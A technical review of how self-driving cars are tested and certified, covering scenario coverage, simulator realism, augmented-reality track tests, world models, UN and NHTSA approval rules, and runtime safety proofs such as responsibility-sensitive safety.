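The case study is an emergency manoeuvre around a truck that blocks a T-junction, with 1,165 feasible combinations of the car's speed and the time to collision. For 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, each combination would need 738 runs. Covering just these two factors at one junction would therefore take about 860,000 runs.

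They ran each of the 1,165 combinations once instead of building such a set. In these runs, the truck always moved at 10 km/h on a high-grip road. The "100 percent" parameter coverage they report refers to these runs and does not extend to other truck speeds or other junctions. They varied the road's grip in two separate series, bringing the total to 1,880 runs. The fine grid was worthwhile because a coarse grid of 25 runs had misplaced the boundary of the avoidable crashes by up to half a second.

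### Weighting by exposure and severity

All the coverage percentages so far treat every bin, combination or pattern as equally important. Li and colleagues argue that a quantitative evaluation should take into account how often incidents occur and how severe they are. A made-up example shows how much this can change a coverage figure. A vehicle meets three situations, and the tester has covered the first two:

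| Situation | Share of driving | Harm if mishandled | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in clear weather | 90% | 1 | yes |
| A cut-in | 9% | 5 | yes |
| A pedestrian on an unlit road | 1% | 100 | no |

Counting situations gives a coverage of 67 percent. Weighting each situation by exposure, its share of driving, raises coverage to 99 percent. Weighting by exposure multiplied by harm lowers it to 57 percent, because the untested situation then has a weight of 1.00 out of a total of 2.35. The lowest of the three figures is the most relevant to a decision about safety.

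The weights are hard to obtain. Exposure is least certain for rare situations, where severity often matters most, and how much more a death should count than a dented door is partly a value judgement. Arab and colleagues define seven levels of loss, from a dissatisfied customer to a death, but weight their estimates of success only by exposure.

Weighting also doesn't account for unlisted situations. In the example, the three shares add up to 100 percent, so anything not on the list gets no weight. A tester with suitable driving records could use the Good–Turing estimate to reserve some weight for new types of event, but would have to guess how harmful they are.

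### Whether a pass says anything about untested cases

Li and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that current driving systems are too inconsistent for coverage criteria to be valid. A coverage figure is useful only if a tested case can stand for untested ones. This requires rationality and determinacy, which most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked. Five failed easier cases after passing harder ones. None was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking.

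In one test, CARLA's autopilot approached an intersection at 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of another car. The researchers then started a new run from a state the autopilot had reached during the first run, 2.7 metres further on and travelling at 6.3 metres per second. This time it accelerated less and collided with the other car. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had already slowed to it from 30.

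Some of the inconsistencies involve factors that hardly any tester would list. An AI driving model called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both, although the extra car should have made no difference. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after they rotated the vehicles' arrangement on the map.

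This is a serious problem for bins, spheres and GUARD, which all use one result to represent others nearby. Li and colleagues didn't find exceptions everywhere, but where they did, crashes in cases easier than ones the autopilot had passed made up between 1.7 and 7.3 percent of the test cases. At that rate, a statistical model could still predict most results correctly, but the rate is far too high to assume that an untested case is safe.

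Random sampling from natural traffic gives a failure rate without assuming that neighbouring cases have the same result. Li and colleagues accept this in principle, but note that it takes many scenarios.

They also propose a coverage measure for short conflicts in which one other vehicle has priority. The measure is the share of safely passable cases that a few very difficult tests can represent. It is valid only for rational and determinate systems, and they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in a system that consists of a single neural network. For today's systems, a high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle can handle the untested situations. A low figure is more informative because it shows which situations nobody has tried.

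### What test engineers say

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, asked people who do this work how they decide that they have tested enough. They interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Belgium, Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Sweden, for about an hour each. Most worked for large vehicle manufacturers. The researchers identified 13 challenges and sorted them into four groups:

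| Group | Examples | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases with too little variety | Keep adding road data and generated scenarios |
| Realism of simulation and deployment | Simulated sensors that differ from real ones; software that behaves differently once installed in the car | More realistic simulators; new tests after installation |
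| Running and observing tests | Unstable systems; failures that don't recur; incomplete logs; lack of time | Remote access to logs; no general answer for failures that don't recur |
| Deciding whether the evidence is enough | No agreed meaning of "safe enough"; weak safety arguments for learned systems; no comparable benchmarks | Shared benchmarks; no general answer for the other two |

The participants used a mixture of rules to decide when to stop testing. One compared the results with requirements set beforehand. Two used measures of performance and coverage. One of them also relied on engineering experience where the boundary was unclear, and the other described releasing the software in stages with mileage targets. Two said time and resources influenced how much they tested.

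Song and colleagues report that participants had several ideas for enlarging a collection of scenarios, but that nobody named an established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient. One participant warned that scenarios generated by AI or by optimisation can become unrepresentative of actual driving, so a larger collection isn't necessarily better.

Nine interviews can't show how common these practices are. Seven of the participants came through the researchers' contacts, and none was based in the United States. The participants described their own work, and the researchers did not observe the testing or inspect its results. An employee of a large company may also not know every testing method it uses, or may not be free to discuss them all.

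No participant from the nine companies mentioned such a method. Even if the companies had been a random sample, and each participant would have mentioned a method if their company had one, up to 28 percent of all companies could still have one, at 95 percent confidence. The interviews are better evidence that experienced testers struggle with the question than that nobody has answered it. Earlier studies of the industry also identified scenario coverage as a problem, so the difficulty is probably not limited to these nine companies.

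## Real cars on test tracks, and how far simulators can be trusted

The engineers Song and colleagues interviewed complained that simulated sensors differ from real ones and that software behaves differently after installation in the car. More simulation can't reveal either problem. Driving a real car on a test track can, but staging dangerous traffic there with real vehicles is slow and risky. Augmented-reality testing avoids this by putting a real car in simulated traffic.

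### A real car in simulated traffic

The car drives itself around an empty track while a computer simulates the same track with other vehicles on it. The two exchange data many times a second:

1. The car sends its position and speed to the computer by radio.
2. The simulation moves its copy of the car to that position.
3. The simulated vehicles react, for example by braking or cutting in.
4. The computer sends their positions back to the car.
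5. The car's software responds to them as it would to real vehicles, and the actual car brakes or steers.

A crash happens only on the computer, when the copy of the car overlaps a simulated vehicle.

Feng and colleagues used this set-up to test their sampling method, which makes dangerous manoeuvres more common and then corrects for it. The test car was a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. They drove it on a 4 km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on Mcity, an urban test track with roundabouts and intersections. The radio link added an average delay of 33 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves about one metre.

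On each track, they continued until the relative half-width of the estimated crash rate reached 0.3:

| Track | Tests driven | Tests needed in natural traffic | Reduction | Implied crash rate per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway loop | about 156 | 25 million | 160,000 times | 1.2 in a million |
| Mcity | about 117 | 21 million | 180,000 times | 1.4 in a million |

The last column follows from the 30/p rule for natural traffic. If each highway test was one lap, the car drove about 620 km instead of 100 million km.

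Simulated crashes must have been frequent for so few tests to give this precision. Even with equal weights, this precision would require about 25 crashes in the 156 highway tests, or one test in six.

The reduction is roughly a hundred times larger than in the purely simulated experiments, probably because the traffic was simpler. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with their full traffic model, too many for a university group, so for the track runs they replaced it with two standard formulas, one for following a car and one for changing lanes, and added some randomness. The results show that the method can work with a real car, but the crash rates in the table are not estimates for Michigan's roads.

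### What the radio messages bypass

The track runs tested the planning software, controller, brakes, steering and tyres on a real road surface, along with the delays between them. They did not test whether the car could detect other vehicles, because it received their positions by radio. Feng and colleagues also drew the simulated vehicles into the car's camera images, but the car did not depend on those images to locate them. A car that often overlooks motorcycles could therefore do well in this test. The test car located itself using a detailed map and high-precision satellite positioning.

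One remedy is to alter the sensor data. The self-driving truck company Waabi does this on its test track, according to its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *The ultimate driving test for AI*. A simulator in the truck adds virtual road users to the live camera and laser-scanner data within a few milliseconds, so the perception software must detect them. Waabi can stage a head-on encounter with a simulated drunk driver this way without endangering anyone. Urtasun writes that the company has used the method for more than two years, but she gives no test results.

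A small experiment suggests the choice of test method matters a lot. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same tests in four ways with a model car on indoor tracks. They compared an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands, with a modular system that has separate software for detecting obstacles, planning and control. The car had to stay in its lane and steer around stationary obstacles.

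| Runs that failed | Real car and sensors | Everything simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

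In simulation, the end-to-end system failed on a course that the real car handled every time, and passed in a room where the real car always left the lane. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data produced the same number of failures as the real-car tests in every case.

The researchers then gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, and the real car passed all eight runs on the harder course, so its four earlier failures had come from perception. Feng and colleagues' car also received exact positions, so a test like theirs would have missed all four failures.

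With only eight runs in each condition, a difference as large as four failures to none would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The four failures in eight runs with virtual objects are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The obstacles also never moved, so the experiment does not show whether the method reproduces failures in traffic.

### Four sources of simulator error

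Errors in simulated sensor data change whether and when the software detects an object. If the simulation leaves out glare or image noise, the software may recognise a stopped car 0.2 seconds earlier than it would on the road. At 20 metres per second, this gives it an extra 4 metres to stop.

Errors in simulated vehicle dynamics change how the car responds to a command. In the model-car study, the simulated car turned left much too tightly, with a radius of 0.98 metres instead of the real car's 1.79. Right turns were much closer, perhaps because the simulation was tuned using right turns only. Simulated roads can also be inaccurate. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the simulator CARLA has no potholes or brick surfaces, although both strongly affect real driving.

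The other road users may also behave unrealistically, for example by braking more promptly than people do. Even if each simulated driver is realistic, the mix of drivers may be wrong. A simulator with half as many tailgaters as the real road will give the wrong crash rate. This last error matters little when searching for faults, but a great deal when estimating a crash rate.

Using a real car removes the errors from simulating its dynamics, and using real sensor data removes much of the sensor error. Neither improves the simulated traffic, so a track test with a real car and real cameras can still produce a crash rate that is badly wrong.

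### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as results from their naturalistic driving environment. That environment is a model built from two University of Michigan driving datasets. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the dangerous test traffic and the model's traffic, but not for any difference between the model's traffic and real traffic.

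Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once every 2,500 km, but the model produces it only once every 10,000 km. The estimated rate of crashes from this cut-in will be a quarter of the true rate. More tests will narrow the confidence interval but will not correct this error.

Errors like this are most likely for rare manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre appears 10,000 times in the recordings, its estimated frequency has a standard error of about 1 percent from chance alone. If it appears four times, the standard error is about 50 percent. If it never appears, the modeller has to guess its frequency or leave it out.

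The crash rate depends mostly on these poorly measured manoeuvres, since ordinary driving rarely leads to a crash. The published intervals account for the randomness of the tests but not for the uncertainty in the traffic model. If one manoeuvre with a 50 percent standard error caused all the crashes, including that error would widen a reported half-width of 0.3 to almost 0.9.

The model can also get the frequency of combinations of events wrong, even when the frequency of each event is right. Feng and colleagues assume that what a driver does next depends only on the current positions and speeds of the vehicles. Suppose that one driver in 1,000 is drunk and has a 10 percent chance of swerving in any given minute, while the others never swerve. The average is one swerve per 10,000 driver-minutes. In a model based only on this average, the chance of the same driver swerving in two consecutive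 minutes would be one in 100 million. The true chance is one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. Data on speed and position might identify some drunk drivers, but probably not all.

Drivers also differ between places. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the data for its simulations come from instrumented intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Such data could be excellent for Michigan but misleading for a city with many more mopeds.

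The 2023 experiments also left out most of what can make driving dangerous. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a scenario into six layers:

- road geometry
- road furniture and rules
- temporary changes, such as roadworks
- moving objects
- environmental conditions, such as weather
- digital information

The researchers varied only the road geometry and the moving objects, all of which were other vehicles. The results therefore do not cover snow, roadworks, a deer, or a mattress in the lane. They suggest collecting large amounts of data to add other layers, such as weather and roadworks, but this data is hardest to collect for the rarest conditions.

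### Measuring the gap between simulated and real driving

An inaccurate simulator can hide failures that would occur on the road or produce failures that wouldn't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and the road. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 combined measurements of more than one kind, such as perception and vehicle dynamics. Most of this research therefore can't show whether a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road, which is the tester's main question.

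Paired tests address that question more directly. In another 2025 article, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how Waabi recreates a real drive in simulation, lets the same software drive the simulated truck, and compares the two paths. Its score is:

realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 percent. Urtasun argues that comparing paths is better than comparing overall statistics, because a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. For example, the simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre.

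She calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving, which goes much too far. The article doesn't say how many drives Waabi compared, or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, an error of 0.3 percent over 600 metres is 1.8 metres. That is harmless if the simulated truck is slightly ahead of the real one, but a sideways error of that size would put it partly in the next lane. An average can also hide rare errors. A simulator that is perfect in 997 of 1,000 drives and completely wrong in the other three would also score 99.7 percent. The published examples are ordinary motorway manoeuvres, such as taking an exit or making room for merging traffic, and don't show how well the simulator reproduces a near miss.

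In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker Xiaomi tested whether its simulator correctly ranks six versions of its driving software. The rankings in simulation and in real vehicles matched for two faults, dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because a higher score in simulation went with fewer faults on the road, though the paper doesn't explain this.

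This is useful evidence, because a developer often needs to know only which version is better. But with six versions, the 95 percent confidence intervals are very wide, from about −0.24 to −0.99 for lane changes and from −0.09 to −0.98 for braking. The paper presents the two faults as examples and gives no figures for any others. Ranking the versions correctly is also much easier than estimating their failure rates, since a simulator that halved every version's failure rate would still rank them perfectly.

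Checking whether a simulator reproduces rare failures takes many real runs, because it requires real failures for comparison. Suppose a car fails in one real run out of 1,000, and the tester wants 95 percent confidence that the simulator reproduces at least 90 percent of the failures. The simulator would have to reproduce 29 real failures out of 29, because one that reproduced only 90 percent of failures would do this with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 0.05. Collecting 29 failures would take about 29,000 real runs. The tester could get failures sooner by staging difficult situations on a track, but the evidence would cover only the situations that someone thought of staging.

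### Generated worlds

The newest simulators are world models, neural networks trained on large amounts of video to generate what a car's sensors would record next, depending on how the car drives. Developers can use them to create situations their cars have never encountered.

Waymo (2026) announced such a model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements from laser scanners). Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want in words, moving road users, changing traffic lights, or making the car drive differently. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

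A simulator that reconstructs a recorded scene has no data on places the cameras never saw, so its images break down if the car leaves the original route. A world model can fill in those places. It can also use what it has learned from ordinary videos about things Waymo's fleet has never recorded.

Waymo has shown these scenes but has not validated them. Its announcement includes no comparison between generated and real drives, and no measure of how often the car would make the same decisions in both.

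One of Waymo's simulated scenes is an encounter with an elephant. Genie 3 has probably learned from many videos what elephants look like. There is far less data on how an elephant appears to Waymo's lidar, so the model has to infer this from what it learned about other objects. How the elephant reacts to an approaching car is a separate question, and it matters more for safety than how the elephant's skin looks. Nobody knows how often robotaxis will meet elephants, so the scene can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

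The simulation can still reveal a fault. If the car drives straight at the simulated elephant, engineers can test the perception software on real photographs to see whether the problem is genuine. If the car stops, they learn less, because the generated elephant may be easier to detect than a real one. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, which it describes as the most realistic option. The camera view in these simulations comes from a real place, but the model still has to generate the lidar data.

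A developer could test such a model by keeping the fleet's recordings of a rare event, such as a flooded road, out of the training data. The developer could then generate similar scenes and check whether the car responds to them as it did on the road. A match would be better evidence of the model's accuracy than a convincing picture, though success with floods wouldn't prove that the model simulates elephants accurately.

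The Xiaomi paper also shows rare scenes without testing them, including a horse in city traffic, a snow-covered road at night and rocks falling onto a mountain road. Its training data show why such scenes are difficult. The model learned from 5.4 million samples of driving but only 12,000 samples of unusual physical events, such as clips of collisions, from public sources. Another 66,000 samples of such events are labelled "Engine" and "LVM", which seem to mean game-style simulators and other video models. If so, much of what the model learned about collisions came from other simulations.

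Long runs are also difficult because each generated moment becomes part of the input for the next. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between predicting accurately and remaining reliable while a driving system interacts with the model. In one of Xiaomi's tests, the model had to outline an object as a scene developed. The overlap with the correct outline fell from 67 percent at the start to 17 percent after 30 steps. Some of this decline may be unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly where a car will go, but it suggests caution about crashes late in a generated run.

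Xiaomi also used its world model to train driving software, and reports that collisions fell from 12 to 4 in 1,000 test scenes. The test scenes were new, but the same world model generated both the training and the test runs. The software may have learned to drive better or to exploit errors in the world model, and only a comparison in real vehicles or an independent simulator could show which.

### Approval tests that change with the vehicle

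A manufacturer needs to know whether a car meets the rules before selling it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledged that the agency's earlier notices had dealt more with the design of automated vehicles than with how well they drive.

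NHTSA plans to write rules on how automated vehicles drive. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask for comments on a list of "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, wants standards that let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

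A fixed list of tests may not fully provide this certainty. Every manufacturer can see the list, run the tests in advance and get the same cut-in at the same distance, but developers can tune their software to the list, and a fixed test may not give the same result each time. In the model-car study, the modular system failed four of eight real runs on an identical course, so a test with a single run would have passed it half the time.

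Adaptive tests are harder for manufacturers to tune their cars for, but they differ between vehicles. If the traffic reacts to the vehicle, a cautious car and an assertive one will soon be in different situations, even from the same starting point. If the tester also chooses later runs based on earlier results, the two cars may never face the same test. A manufacturer whose car fails could reasonably complain that a competitor's car had an easier test.

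A regulator could standardise the test procedure instead of the list of tests. It would publish the traffic model, the rule for choosing tests, the number of runs and the pass mark, and apply them to every vehicle. Importance sampling suits this better than a search for failures, because its weights convert each car's results into a crash rate in the same natural traffic. The regulator can then compare two cars even though they may have faced different dangerous manoeuvres, which it could not do using the number of failures a search finds.

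Chance would still affect the result. Suppose a car passes if its estimated crash rate is below some limit, and testing stops when the estimate reaches the relative half-width of 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used. A car whose true rate is 10 percent below the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. To be 95 percent sure of passing, its true rate would have to be 23 percent below the limit. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty with more runs, but not remove it. Everyone would also have to accept the traffic model, including the guesses about rare behaviour built into it.

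A sensible compromise would be a short fixed list of tests that every car must pass, plus an adaptive test with a published procedure. The fixed list would give manufacturers a clear minimum, and the adaptive test would make it harder to prepare only for known situations. NHTSA considered a mixture of methods in 2019, when it discussed six ways of checking whether vehicles without manual controls meet existing safety standards, including simulation, pre-programmed test modes and technical documents. In *NHTSA Asks for Comments on Automated Driving Rule*, the Eno Center for Transportation expected effective testing to combine several of them.

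### What the UN rules require

The UN rules rely less on a single test. The vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country has to put into effect through its own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley. The other is a UN Regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as number 185. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will apply to all parties to the underlying agreement that have not objected or declined to apply it. The agreement allows six months for objections, so the regulation should not take effect before the end of January 2027.

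Both texts use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life.

S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that testing methods, including simulation, must be credible. Manufacturers ought to show that a simulator matches reality in the situations where they rely on it. A high realism score on ordinary motorway drives would be weak evidence for a claim about children running into the road.

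The standard of safety is harder to test. The draft from early 2026 required a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that this standard lacked objective criteria and did not define the human baseline. The objection has some merit, because the choice of reference driver can decide whether a crash counts as avoidable, as it did for about a quarter of the crashes that Xiao and colleagues examined. But a precise baseline, such as a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and only brakes, would give manufacturers little reason to build a car that reacts faster or steers around a hazard.

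Much therefore depends on how authorities judge the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) describes a draft guide that would explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply the rules consistently. The plan was to submit a revised version in September 2026, three months after the forum adopted the rules. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

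## Safety proofs and checks made while the car drives

Simulations, track tests and approval tests try out situations before the car meets them. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, so they propose checking only the one the car is in. Before each move, a program checks the plan against a rule or a proof. If the plan fails, the car carries out a safe manoeuvre instead, such as braking to a stop.

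The check can be fairly simple. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) used hand-written rules to check the decisions of a machine-learned planner as it drove on city streets. More ambitious checks come with a mathematical proof that the car will not cause a crash, provided certain assumptions hold.

### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced the best-known set of such rules, called responsibility-sensitive safety. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. Their aim is that a car never causes a crash. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The model turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right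 of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind must keep a gap long enough for a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard, the car behind speeds up until it responds, and then it brakes only moderately. The shortest safe gap is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind accelerates at no more than a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

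Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Before it responds, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
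|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| No acceleration before the response | 35.0 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Assuming an optimistic braking rate for the car itself shortens the required gap the most, but it is risky. If the car keeps a gap of 22 metres and then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because of worn tyres, it will hit the stopped car ahead at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). Humeniuk and colleagues judged cut-ins using a safe distance that is only 9 metres at these speeds, mainly because they assume that both cars brake equally hard.

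When the gap becomes too short, the car behind has to respond. During the response time it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too short. When the danger begins, a gap that was safe until then is still just long enough for the assumed worst case, so the response ends without a collision. The proof repeats this argument for each dangerous moment in turn.

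The car can do this calculation separately for each of the other cars and obey the strictest result. This works because the rules never require it to speed up for a car approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with braking for the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions.

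The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B. Setting B very high makes that unlikely, but makes the automated car so cautious that it obstructs traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set values such as B. Liu and Feng point out that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to verify for every rare event.

The proof also holds only if the vehicle starts with a safe gap, which another driver can remove by cutting in. In the example from the start of this report, the vehicle was travelling at 25 metres per second when a car travelling at 20 metres per second cut in 20 metres ahead. With the values above, the safe gap would be 72 metres. If the other car then braked at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle would hit it even if it began braking just as hard half a second later. The other driver would be responsible under the second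 rule, but the passengers would still be in a crash.

### Checking a plan against every legal movement

Online verification goes further and calculates where every road user could go next. The group behind the 10⁸² estimate, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published a full version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes the method in detail. The program repeats four steps as the car drives:

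1. It calculates every position that each road user could reach over the next few seconds by moving legally and within physical limits. These positions form the reachable set.
2. It takes the path that the car's ordinary planner intends to follow and finds the last moment at which the car could still leave it safely.
3. From that point, it looks for an escape manoeuvre that avoids all the reachable sets. The manoeuvre must end in a state in which the car can remain safe, such as standing in a safe place or following another car at a safe distance.
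4. If it finds one in time, the car drives the first part of the intended path and keeps the escape manoeuvre in memory. Otherwise, the car carries out the one it stored earlier.

The reachable sets grow quickly. If a car is doing 20 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared, it could be 16 to 24 metres further on after one second and 24 to 56 metres further on after two. If the program checked a long plan this way, it would soon find the whole road blocked, so it checks only the first part of the plan and the escape manoeuvre. It looks three to six seconds ahead, according to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020).

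If the car starts in a safe state, it always has an escape manoeuvre that the program has already checked, even if the next check fails or the computer running the program breaks down. Pek proves that the car will never cause a crash as long as the other road users obey the traffic rules built into the program. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it also covers planners that use machine learning. In one simulated test, a learned planner crashed in nine of ten motorway drives when used alone, and in none when it could choose only moves that the program had found safe.

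The legal limits keep the reachable sets small. For example, the program assumes that nobody reverses along a lane or moves into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the program stops assuming that this road user will follow it. This helps only if the car still has time to react after the violation.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Pek tested the method on three scenes recorded in and around Munich: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who walks into the road while looking at his phone. The car avoided a collision in all three. In the left turn and the pedestrian scene, it did so even with a planner that ignored all other road users.

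One weakness of the result in the pedestrian scene is that it depends on a person, or other software, suspecting in time that the pedestrian will break the law. The program normally assumes that pedestrians don't step in front of passing cars, because that is illegal. Pek removed this assumption before the pedestrian left the pavement, and suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to do this.

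Pek also measured how often the program would interfere with ordinary driving. A person drove a BMW four times along a 17 km route between Munich and a nearby town. Pek ran the checks on the recordings afterwards, treating the driver's current control input as the plan for the next six seconds. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

| Why the check failed | Number | Justified, according to Pek |
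|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| The program lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The optimisation software failed | 14 | no |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

A failure rate of 1.6 percent on a drive of 21 minutes comes to almost five failed checks a minute, and more than half of them were unjustified. Some came in clusters, such as the seven caused by a single vehicle entering a car park. Adding right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of false alarms, but the proof would then depend on other drivers giving way when they should.

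Pek reports that the program missed no unsafe situations. However, a situation counted as safe if it met the same rules the program was checking, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### What the sensors miss

Both methods consider only road users that the car has detected. If the car overlooks a cyclist, the cyclist has no reachable set, and a plan that runs into the cyclist passes the check. Pek's program adds imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' range, in case someone is about to come into view, but that doesn't help if the car overlooks a cyclist who is 20 metres away.

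Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving and rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If two systems each made a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1 percent of the errors had a cause that affected both systems, such as thick fog, they would fail together about once in 3 million hours, or 300 times as often. Showing that the design meets the target therefore requires showing that shared causes are extremely rare, which is much harder than measuring how often each system fails.

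### Monitors for unsuitable conditions

Another kind of check looks for signs that the car is leaving its operational design domain, for example because heavy snow has started to fall. The car can then slow down or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping somewhere suitable.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats detecting a change in conditions and responding to it as separate parts of the safety argument. It suggests tracking how often the car misses snowfall and how often a minimal risk manoeuvre gets it to the intended state. Good detection isn't enough by itself, since one driverless car detected flood water and still drove on.

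A car can also meet something unfamiliar without leaving its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes that domain from the conditions that the car's machine-learned model represents. For example, a person lying on a dry city street in daylight may be within the domain but outside what the model has learned.

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) staged that case in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. A monitor trained to detect unfamiliar scenes flagged the person lying in the road, and the car made an emergency stop. A second monitor compared what two perception systems detected. When the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it, the camera system reported a truck and the laser system reported no vehicle, so the car stopped. The disagreement didn't show which system was wrong, but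 stopping made sense regardless because the box was in the way.

After retraining on the recording of the person, the perception software recognised the same kind of scene and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This result doesn't show how the software would handle a person in a different position or on a different road. Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also haven't yet tested the planned switch to a backup perception system.

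### How often monitors are right

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) measured how well general-purpose AI models recognise driving conditions in pictures. The test covered 232 conditions, from types of road marking to weather, with ten pictures of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 73 percent correctly, which the researchers consider too low for it to be the car's only monitor. Newer models may do better, but most of the pictures were taken in daylight and showed the condition clearly, so the task was probably easier than monitoring a real drive.

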